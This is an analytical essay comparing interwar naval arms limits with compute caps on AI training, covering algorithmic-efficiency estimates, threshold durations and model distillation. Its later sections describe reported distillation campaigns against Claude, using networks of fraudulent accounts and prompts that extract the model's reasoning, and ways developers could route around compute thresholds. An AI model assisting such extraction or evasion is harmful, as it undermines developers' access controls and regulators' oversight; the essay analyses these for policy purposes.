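Costlow's first lesson is that arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made. He quotes Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, who said before the conference that there was "no chance" of building the planned fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. This is in tension with Costlow's lesson about displaced competition. If Japan would have given up most of those ships without a treaty, it would also have had money for cruisers and submarines, and the treaty displaced less competition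 than it seems. Japan might still have built a few more battleships and fewer cruisers without the treaty, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The historian John Kuehn has made the strongest case that the treaty changed a navy for the better. His book *Agents of Innovation* studies the US Navy's General Board. In a 2009 U.S. Naval Institute article about the book, also titled *Agents of Innovation*, he wrote that the navy's interwar innovations came about "in part because of the constraints" of the treaty. The treaty barred the United States from fortifying its island bases in the western Pacific, so a fleet sent against Japan would have to cross the ocean without them. In 1925 Eberle recommended making up for the missing bases with modernised battleships, longer-range submarines and more carrier aviation, as well as the cruisers.

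Pearlman (2010), in a review of Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, says that Kuehn proves "hands down" that the treaty froze battleship construction and still left the US Navy stronger by 1941. That seems too confident. Dingman, who draws on Kuehn's work, credits the combination of treaty limits and tight budgets, and the two are hard to separate when Congress funded only two of the eight cruisers it had authorised. He also reports that the same treaties reinforced conservatism in the Royal Navy and encouraged Japanese admirals to fixate on ratios and a single decisive battle. If the limits naturally led to innovation, all three navies should have innovated. The American navy had a specific problem to solve, how to operate across the Pacific without bases, and the treaty made it worse.

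### Whether the new competition was more dangerous

The competition that followed the treaty was much smaller than the one it replaced. Arms Control Wonk puts the capital ships given up at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. Those figures include old ships that the navies would soon have retired, but the twelve largest ships of the American programme of 1916 alone would have totalled about 520,000 tons, at about 43,000 tons each. The 45 heavy-gunned cruisers that all five powers laid down from 1922 to 1929 had a combined treaty tonnage of less than 450,000. The fifteen British cruisers among them cost about as much as four battleships like *Nelson*.

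Cruiser competition between Britain and the United States was also less dangerous. The dispute caused real anger, especially at Geneva in 1927, but neither government was likely to go to war over it. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, dismissed it as a quarrel over "silly little cruisers". The 1931 article gave another reason to worry less. A navy that used its tonnage on 8-inch cruisers had less for small, fast ships that could raid merchant shipping, so the treaty cruiser was in this sense a defensive choice.

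The shift was more dangerous between the United States and Japan. The battleship ratio of 5:3 was supposed to leave Japan too weak to attack across the Pacific, but Japan competed in ship types the ratio did not cover. According to the historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design in these years and meant its cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. The new types were also harder for a rival to assess. A naval staff could compare two battle fleets by counting ships and guns, but before 1941 nobody knew how many battleships a carrier was worth, and Japan could turn a light cruiser into a heavy one in a few months in dock. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 with aircraft from six carriers, including *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

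## Allowing for efficiency gains under a fixed limit

Besides moving into the categories that the treaties left open, navies learned to build stronger ships within the same tonnage. A limit of 35,000 tons allowed a better battleship in 1937 than in 1922, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP will allow a better model next year than it does now. Whoever sets a limit has to guess how fast designers will improve their efficiency, and AI developers improve theirs far faster than naval architects did.

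### More fighting power per ton

Designers saved weight in most parts of a ship. Riveted hull plates needed overlapping edges and extra strips of steel at the joints. Welding joined the plates edge to edge, and by the usual estimate it saved about 15% of the hull weight of the German *Deutschland*. Engineers raised the pressure and temperature of steam, so smaller boilers and turbines could deliver the same power. Thin armour could not stop a heavy shell, so designers took it off the bow and stern and put thick armour over the magazines, engines and gun mountings. They also saved weight by using triple turrets. Each heavy turret sits on an armoured shaft that reaches down towards the magazines, so nine guns in three triple turrets need fewer shafts and a shorter stretch of armoured hull than eight guns in four twin turrets.

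Two American battleships that entered service eighteen years apart illustrate the combined effect.

| | *Colorado* | *North Carolina* |
|---|---|---|
| Entered service | 1923 | 1941 |
| Displacement | 32,600 tons | 36,600 tons |
| Main guns | Eight 16-inch, in twin turrets | Nine 16-inch, in triple turrets |
| Weight of one full salvo | 16,900 pounds | 24,300 pounds |
| Engine power | 28,900 horsepower | 121,000 horsepower |
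| Speed | 21 knots | 28 knots |
| Thickest side armour | 13.5 inches | 12 inches, sloped |

*North Carolina* weighed about 12% more than *Colorado*, but its salvo was 44% heavier and it was a third faster. (*Colorado*'s tonnage follows an older American measure that included some fuel, so the true difference in weight was a little larger.) However, *North Carolina*'s designers had expected the 14-inch gun limit of 1936 to hold, so they armoured it only against shells of that size.

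The closest earlier match for *North Carolina* is the class of battlecruisers that Britain ordered in 1921 and cancelled under the treaty. They would have displaced 48,400 tons and carried nine 16-inch guns at about 32 knots. In the sixteen years between the two designs, the weight of such a ship fell by about a quarter, or less than 2% a year. Even that rate overstates the efficiency gain, because *North Carolina* was slower and had thinner armour.

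### The cost of saving too much weight

A ship's hull and engines sit low, while its guns and torpedo tubes sit on deck. A designer who makes the hull and engines lighter and uses the saved weight for more weapons raises the ship's centre of gravity. When a ship leans to one side, the water pushes up harder on the lower side and turns it upright again. A high centre of gravity weakens this effect, and beyond some angle the ship capsizes.

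The Japanese torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a gale off Sasebo on 12 March 1934, less than three weeks after entering service. Only 13 of the 113 men aboard survived. It was one of the 535-ton boats that Japan built to take advantage of the exemption for small vessels. The navy recovered the hull, found it badly top-heavy and began checking its other new ships. It rebuilt *Tomozuru* and its sisters with ballast, smaller guns and half as many torpedo tubes. It also removed three of the nine tubes from each of the *Hatsuharu*-class destroyers, which were designed at only about 1,400 tons.

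Lightly built hulls could also break. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet, assembled for annual manoeuvres, steamed into a typhoon east of Japan. The waves tore the bows off two *Fubuki*-class destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and damaged many other ships, and 54 men died. Welding was partly to blame, because the yards had adopted it before they fully understood how it distorted and weakened steel. The navy went back to riveting the most stressed parts of the hull and reinforced its existing ships, which added more than 300 tons to a *Fubuki* and slowed it by about four knots. The ships had looked efficient partly because they had too little safety margin, so a foreign naval staff that compared guns per ton would have overrated them until the storms.

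AI has a milder version of this problem. Developers can tune a model to score well on public tests, which makes it look more capable for its compute than it is in ordinary use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats this as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical about fast progress, because some of what models learn does carry over to new tasks.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

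Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually express its growth as a yearly factor. If the factor is 3, a developer needs a third of the compute to match a model trained a year earlier. The gain includes improvements in training data as well as in algorithms, and better data may account for most of it.

Researchers estimate the factor in two main ways. They can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the required compute falls. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates capability, compute and release date across many models. The most cited estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, relied mainly on the second method. It covered language models from 2012 to 2023, counted only pre-training, and found a factor of about 3.

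Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and arrived at about 6. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the uncertainty is so large. On their scale the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Let k be the number of units that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Compute then explains 0.7k of the yearly improvement, since log10(5) is about 0.7, and efficiency must explain the rest:

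log10(r) = (0.55 − 0.7k) / k

Here r is the yearly efficiency factor. It is 5.6 if k is 0.38, but 3.3 if k is 0.45 and almost 14 if k is 0.30. The value of k comes from comparing models that one developer trained in different sizes with the same methods. The paper's main analysis had only twelve suitable models, all from Meta's Llama families.

The highest well-known figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty contains the 10^24 cap. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The slopes ranged from about 2x a year at one level of the index to about 30,000x at another. The median was 16x, and an average that Scher weighted by judgement was nearly 60x.

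Rohin Shah, one of the *Rosetta Stone* paper's co-authors, replied that such a wide spread showed that the method was unreliable. He also thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests and because newer models use more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. But he agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress, and he and Scher made similar forecasts. Both started from a September 2025 DeepSeek model that took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected someone to match its score within a year using a twentieth of that compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth.

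A newer study gives an estimate nearer the low end. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models and separated methods shared across the field from those particular to one company. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 7.5 in roughly twenty months, or about 3.4x a year. They also found that a single company's models could differ more than fortyfold in efficiency, so a statistical model that assumes all developers are equally efficient at any given date can be badly wrong. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could have made the 2024 estimate of progress as much as nine times too fast.

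| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's estimate of 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, on updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field, 2022–2025 | About 3.4 | Not given as a yearly rate |
| Scher | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
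| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The choice of summary matters for policy. A government that relied on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would find a range of 2 to 6, from a study published in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that estimates still differed by a factor of ten.

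### Matching an old model and building a better one

Repeating an earlier result with less compute is easier than producing a model better than any before it, because followers know the result is possible and can learn from the leaders' methods and models. Scher calls this catch-up progress and cautions that it does not measure how fast frontier models improve.

Mertens and colleagues found that better methods contributed much less at the frontier than at modest levels of performance. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on one benchmark fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, or at least sixfold a year. The compute used to train the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, and compute explained 80% to 90% of frontier performance.

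A regulator worried that a known capability will spread should therefore use the catch-up rate. For a capability that no model has yet, the rate of progress at the frontier matters more, and the evidence on that rate depends heavily on the size of the training runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 work implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with older components restored and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same loss. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they took from published research accounted for less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

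The explanation seems to be that a few inventions save more compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, from experiments that used little more than 10^18 FLOP to about 10^23.

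If they are right, researchers measured efficiency while training runs grew every year, and counted some of the benefit of scale as progress in methods. A developer held at 10^24 FLOP would not get that benefit. The criticism applies less to catch-up figures, which track models as they get smaller. But under a cap, nobody could legally train new, larger models for the small ones to learn from, so catch-up would probably slow too.

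### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today and the law limits training to L. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the same capability takes C / r^t after t years. It comes within the limit when C / r^t equals L. Writing G for the ratio C / L, this gives r^t = G, and so:

years = log(G) / log(r)

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs 100 times as much compute as a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows, so G is 100. The table shows how long the limit lasts for this gap and two others.

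| Yearly efficiency factor | G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit adds the same amount of time, a little over two years if efficiency improves 3x a year but less than seven months if it improves 60x a year. The reduction has a serious drawback, because a limit of 10^23 instead of 10^24 would forbid many more models that nobody considers dangerous.

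The same formula gives a very different result for ships. The British battlecruisers of 1921 displaced 1.38 times the 35,000-ton limit. At an improvement of 1.76% a year, the rate implied by the comparison with *North Carolina*, a ship of that power would have fitted under the limit after about nineteen years, but the Washington treaty lasted less than fifteen. Ships improved slowly enough that the negotiators could set a number once and leave it, which matters when the treaty is cited as a precedent for a fixed compute cap.

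The formula makes several assumptions:

- Efficiency improves at a constant rate, and the cap doesn't change that rate.
- The rate for the dangerous capability is the same as the average across benchmarks.
- Everyone below the limit can use the best methods. In practice the first developer to get under it may be years ahead of a typical one.
- Developers obey the limit, and all the capability comes from training, not from computation when the model is used.
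- Somebody has already built the capability, so that C is known.

The first assumption could fail in a worrying direction if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli models a company whose computing power and human staff stay fixed while its AI researchers improve. Progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of the simulations, and the present rate of efficiency gains was by far the largest source of uncertainty. If efficiency gains accelerated, every figure in the table would be too high.

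For planning a cap, a factor of 3 to 10 a year seems more sensible than 60, because the highest estimates come from a period when small models could learn from ever larger ones. At that rate, training runs under a limit of 10^24 could match what now takes 10^26 in about two to four years. *The Closing Window* notes that falling requirements also let people train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Lowering the legal limit does not address those clusters.

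A cap would still slow progress at the frontier, even if it had no effect on research. The largest training runs use about five times as much compute each year and, at r = 3, get three times as much from each operation, so effective compute (operations adjusted for efficiency) grows about fifteenfold a year. Under a cap only the threefold gain would remain, and effective compute would take about two and a half years to grow as much as it now does in one.

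### Whether a cap would slow the research itself

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might also reduce r. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Like Scher, Barnett published the work through MIRI. Each estimate is the total compute for all the models trained in the innovation's original paper. The transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The largest total was 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, for a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

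Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. Most of these were ways to divide the same calculation among many chips. Dividing the calculation doesn't change its result, so researchers can check the method without training a whole model, but some of the tests needed hundreds or thousands of chips for a short time.

A count from Barnett's list shows how many of the innovations would have fitted within various limits on the total compute for a project's experiments.

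| Limit on experiments | Innovations still possible | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 | 39% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 50% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 67% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 81% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 100% |

Barnett's examples are a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and a limit of eight H100 chips. Either would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on the list. The 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty would have ruled out none of them. That limit is even looser than this suggests, because it applies to each training run and not to a project's total. The new American export rule sets a threshold of about 760 H100s, which is also more hardware than researchers used for any innovation for which Barnett could find a figure.

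The method could understate or overstate the effect of a cap. Papers report the experiments that worked, so the totals leave out failures and early exploration. They often leave out later full-scale tests too. Barnett could not see what the closed laboratories do, and did not cover post-training. These gaps make a cap look weaker than it would be. Other features of the data may make it look stronger, because the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would presumably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The list also counts every innovation equally. Gundlach and colleagues consider two changes most important, the transformer and a better balance of model size and data. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed the first but blocked the study that found the second, which took about 10^23 FLOP.

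Other researchers think that progress depends much more on large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also make an idea look worse than it would at a larger scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several techniques on two sizes of small model. Some helped at both sizes and together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others, which they had expected to help only at large scale, made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. A researcher who could train only small models would have had good reason to discard the second group. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the need for large experiments, so they may overstate how far research could accelerate on fixed hardware.

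Some evidence suggests that compute is not a strict bottleneck. A writer for Epoch AI points out that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data was the reason, but still leans towards compute being a serious constraint.

This dispute has limited bearing on how long a cap stays effective. An invention that helps only above 10^24 FLOP is no use to a developer who obeys a limit of 10^24, so the limit would last no longer without it. The limit would last longer if there were fewer inventions that work below it, but a limit on single training runs leaves researchers free to run as many smaller experiments as they can afford. It also gives them a strong reason to look for better methods, as the 10,000-ton limit did for cruiser designers.

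A limit on each developer's total compute would restrict research more directly, and its effect could increase over time. The compute used to develop innovations has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, Barnett expects that by 2028 the median innovation that needs significant compute will take about 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

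## Accounting for distillation and the reuse of trained models

A developer can get more from a fixed amount of compute by inventing better methods or by starting from an already trained model. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" and gains some of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

Distillation can make a student model much more capable than its own training compute would suggest, so a threshold that counts only the student's compute may understate its capability. The naval treaties did not face a comparable problem, because a navy could not copy a rival's battleship by observing it in action, and even copying with the builder's help saved no tonnage. Japan ordered the battlecruiser *Kongo* from a British yard before the First World War and then built three more to the same design at home, and each copy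 weighed about as much as the original.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To distil a teacher model's skill at mathematics, for example, a developer has the teacher write out solutions to a large set of problems and throws away those with wrong answers. The developer then trains the student model on the remaining solutions as on any other text, adjusting its parameters so that each token the teacher wrote becomes more likely.

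A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use those too. At each position in the text, the student then tries to minimise:

loss = − Σ p_T(w) × log p_S(w)

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. If the student trains on text alone, p_T is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. With the full probabilities, the student also learns that "so" would have done nearly as well as "therefore" and that "although" would have been a mistake. Usually only the teacher's owner, or someone with a downloaded copy, can see all of these probabilities, while a paying customer mostly sees text.

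Training the student takes little compute because the teacher has already done the searching. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts at each problem, and the model typically learns only at the end of each one whether its answer was right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes distillation as a division of labour in which the compute-intensive teacher explores and verifies and the student executes quickly. The student also gets a correction at every token instead of one per attempt. According to a survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this kind of feedback can match the results of reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times less compute in a variant where a model acts as its own teacher.

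### A test with and without a teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. One copy learned from 800,000 samples that R1 had generated, without any reinforcement learning. The other instead went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both copies, R1 itself, a much smaller model distilled from R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

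| Test | R1 (teacher) | 32B, distilled | 32B, reinforcement learning only | 1.5B, distilled | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 28.9 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 33.8 | 49.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 | 16.9 | 32.9 |

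The distilled 32B model scored higher than the one without a teacher and lower than R1 on every test. The two copies were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training method, but the gaps in competition mathematics and programming are large.

If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, the student's extra training took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek used roughly ninety times as much, around 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, to turn V3 into R1 and its forerunner. But Alibaba trained the student's base model on 18 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the pre-training of V3. In total, the student took about as much compute as its teacher. Distillation let it skip most of the compute for learning to reason, which is a much smaller saving than people worried about evasion usually have in mind.

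This test is dated, and current models are far ahead of all five in the table. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) used a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. It compared ordinary reinforcement learning, distillation in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts, and a combination of the two. Based on the two models' sizes, running the teacher adds about a quarter to the computation for each update. The paper calls this overhead marginal, and after the early stage the combined method took less time per step than reinforcement learning because the student had learned from the teacher to give shorter answers. These comparisons exclude the computation used to train the teacher.

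### Other ways to reuse a model

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reviewed the main kinds of reuse and proposed a legal remedy for each. They wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force, so their American figures use its threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Method | What the developer reuses | Reported saving | Proposed remedy |
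|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A finished model, trained further on selected data | No single figure | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Distillation | A teacher's outputs | Up to about 10x | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students |
| Kickstarting | A trained agent's demonstrations | About 10x fewer steps | As for distillation |
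| Reincarnation | An earlier agent's training | 10–15x to match the earlier agent, 2–5x to surpass it | As for distillation |
| Model expansion | A small model's parameters, placed inside a larger one | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 (US), or a tenth of that (EU) |

Kickstarting and reincarnation both come from reinforcement learning. A kickstarted student imitates its teacher early on but also learns from its own rewards, so it can outperform the teacher. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent performed 42% better at the end of training than an agent trained from scratch. These results come mostly from agents that play games or control simulated bodies and may not carry over to language models. In model expansion, the developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch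 because part of it is already trained.

The 15% rule for fine-tuning rests on a short calculation. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to leave out routine adjustments and catch "disguised model retraining", so they looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. They took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest reliable sign and used the scaling exponent of 0.15:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

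This is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up. But the calculation treats the whole loss as removable. In the DeepMind fit that supplied the exponent, most of a large model's loss remains however much compute is used. Cutting the total loss of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, by 2% would take about three times the compute. The 15% line is therefore probably too low for ordinary text, although developers choose fine-tuning data because it helps more than ordinary text does. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the line higher, at a third of the original compute. A company that uses more than that to modify someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one.

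The tenfold figure for distillation is also doubtful. It comes largely from students that are about a tenth of their teacher's size, and these smaller models may not perform as well as their teachers. In the one comparison shown at equal performance, the best distilled models used 60% less compute than models trained normally, a 2.5-fold reduction. It would also be hard to apply a tenfold lower threshold only to developers who use distillation heavily. Many developers now include some model-written text in their training data, so the lower threshold could easily replace the higher one in practice.

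### Whose compute counts

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 10^24 FLOP on text from a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The teacher uses 400 billion parameters for each token and generates a trillion tokens for the student. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
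|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| That, and writing the text | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both, and a twentieth of the teacher's training, if it has 20 students | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both, and all of the teacher's training | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| The student's own training, multiplied by ten for distillation | 1.0 × 10^25 | Exactly at the line | No |

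The first two rules are easy to apply, but they treat this student much like a model that learned from ordinary web pages. They also permit what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher: a developer could train a large model, never release it, and sell only students below the threshold. To find the teacher, a regulator would have to look for models that stay inside the company. None of the regimes Ansari examined can independently verify that developers have not used distillation to get around a threshold.

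Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward each student closes that gap but creates a worse problem. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a tiny model on a thousand of the teacher's answers would be responsible for 10^26 FLOP. The teacher's compute could instead be divided among its students, but each student's total would then depend on how many others exist. The student in the table would be above the EU threshold if there were ten students instead of twenty, and it could drop below again if someone trained more.

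A minimum size helps exempt hobbyists. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, but only if its own compute cost more than $5 million. This is close to the first remedy Pistillo and Villalobos propose. It avoids adding the teacher's compute to the student's, because a regulator only needs to establish which model was the teacher and whether it was above the threshold.

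Even that can be hard when the teacher belongs to another firm. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so the student's developer may have to guess whether the teacher is above the threshold. The student's developer may also have broken the teacher's terms of use, in which case an honest declaration would mean admitting the breach. The teacher's owner can see the requests but not the training run that uses the answers. Some of the text also arrives through intermediaries. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

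If the teacher model is open to download, its owner can't see how it is used, because the student's developer runs it on its own chips. The teacher's training compute may at least be public, but the teacher may itself have been trained on another model's output. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among other models, to write early training data for its Inkling model. US agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. If both claims are true, a full count of the compute behind Inkling would have to go back through a Chinese model to an American one.

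A developer can also train on another model's output by accident. DeepSeek's researchers have written that they did not deliberately train V3 on text from OpenAI's models, but that some web pages they collected contained many answers those models had written. Developers train nearly every new language model on pages like these, so a rule that counts every teacher model would have to exclude incidental text, and someone would have to decide which text was incidental.

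### Accusations between rivals

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused the company of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, OpenAI said that Chinese companies were using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to reach its models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also reported the widespread complaint that the American companies had themselves trained on other people's work without permission.

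The most detailed claims come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 accounts, that mixed distillation requests with ordinary traffic. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produces step-by-step text for training a student model. The table combines that post with two later disclosures, the first reported in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) and the second in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

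| Disclosed by Anthropic | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
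| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic's September report linked the Alibaba accounts because they all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. The evidence is specific, but it comes from a competitor that also campaigns for chip export controls, and outsiders can't check the logs. The periods also differ, so the rise over the year could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

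The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model gained. The 150,000 that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the samples DeepSeek used to train its own small students from R1. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be an enormous training set if most were usable. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful", but the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

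In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The same objection would apply to DeepSeek's published compute figure.

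Some of the advisory's claims don't match the models' release dates. It lists Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and the earliest of the three American models came out that July. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The advisory is a government's accusation against a rival's companies, so I would not treat it as independent confirmation of how much they gained from distillation.

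China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to contain Chinese developers. The American response has been cautious. The advisory recommends that companies share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for a trade blacklist in 2025 but that the government had held off listing it. The Commerce Department blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba in November 2026, citing the risk of chips reaching unauthorised users, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba denies diverting any chips.

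A commentary in Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. If that is right, which is plausible, some of the catch-up in algorithmic efficiency that researchers have measured is due to the use of other people's compute. But nobody has published a figure for how much of it is.

### What students can't get from a teacher

DeepSeek's smallest student shows how uneven the transfer can be. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but only about half as high in programming. It got 34% on the science questions, where guessing among four choices would get 25%. A regulator who saw only the mathematics scores would have badly overrated it. The larger student came closer to R1 on all of these tests, but they use problems with checkable answers, the kind R1 was best at demonstrating. They don't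 show whether a student can match its teacher on long projects or in a field its training samples didn't cover. For a trigger threshold, testing the student for the dangerous ability would be more informative than tracing which models it was derived from.

Distillation also requires a teacher model that is better than the student at something. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical but that further advances may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A compute cap that binds everyone would therefore limit the supply of new teachers, unless developers gave a model enough time on each problem that its answers could train a better one.

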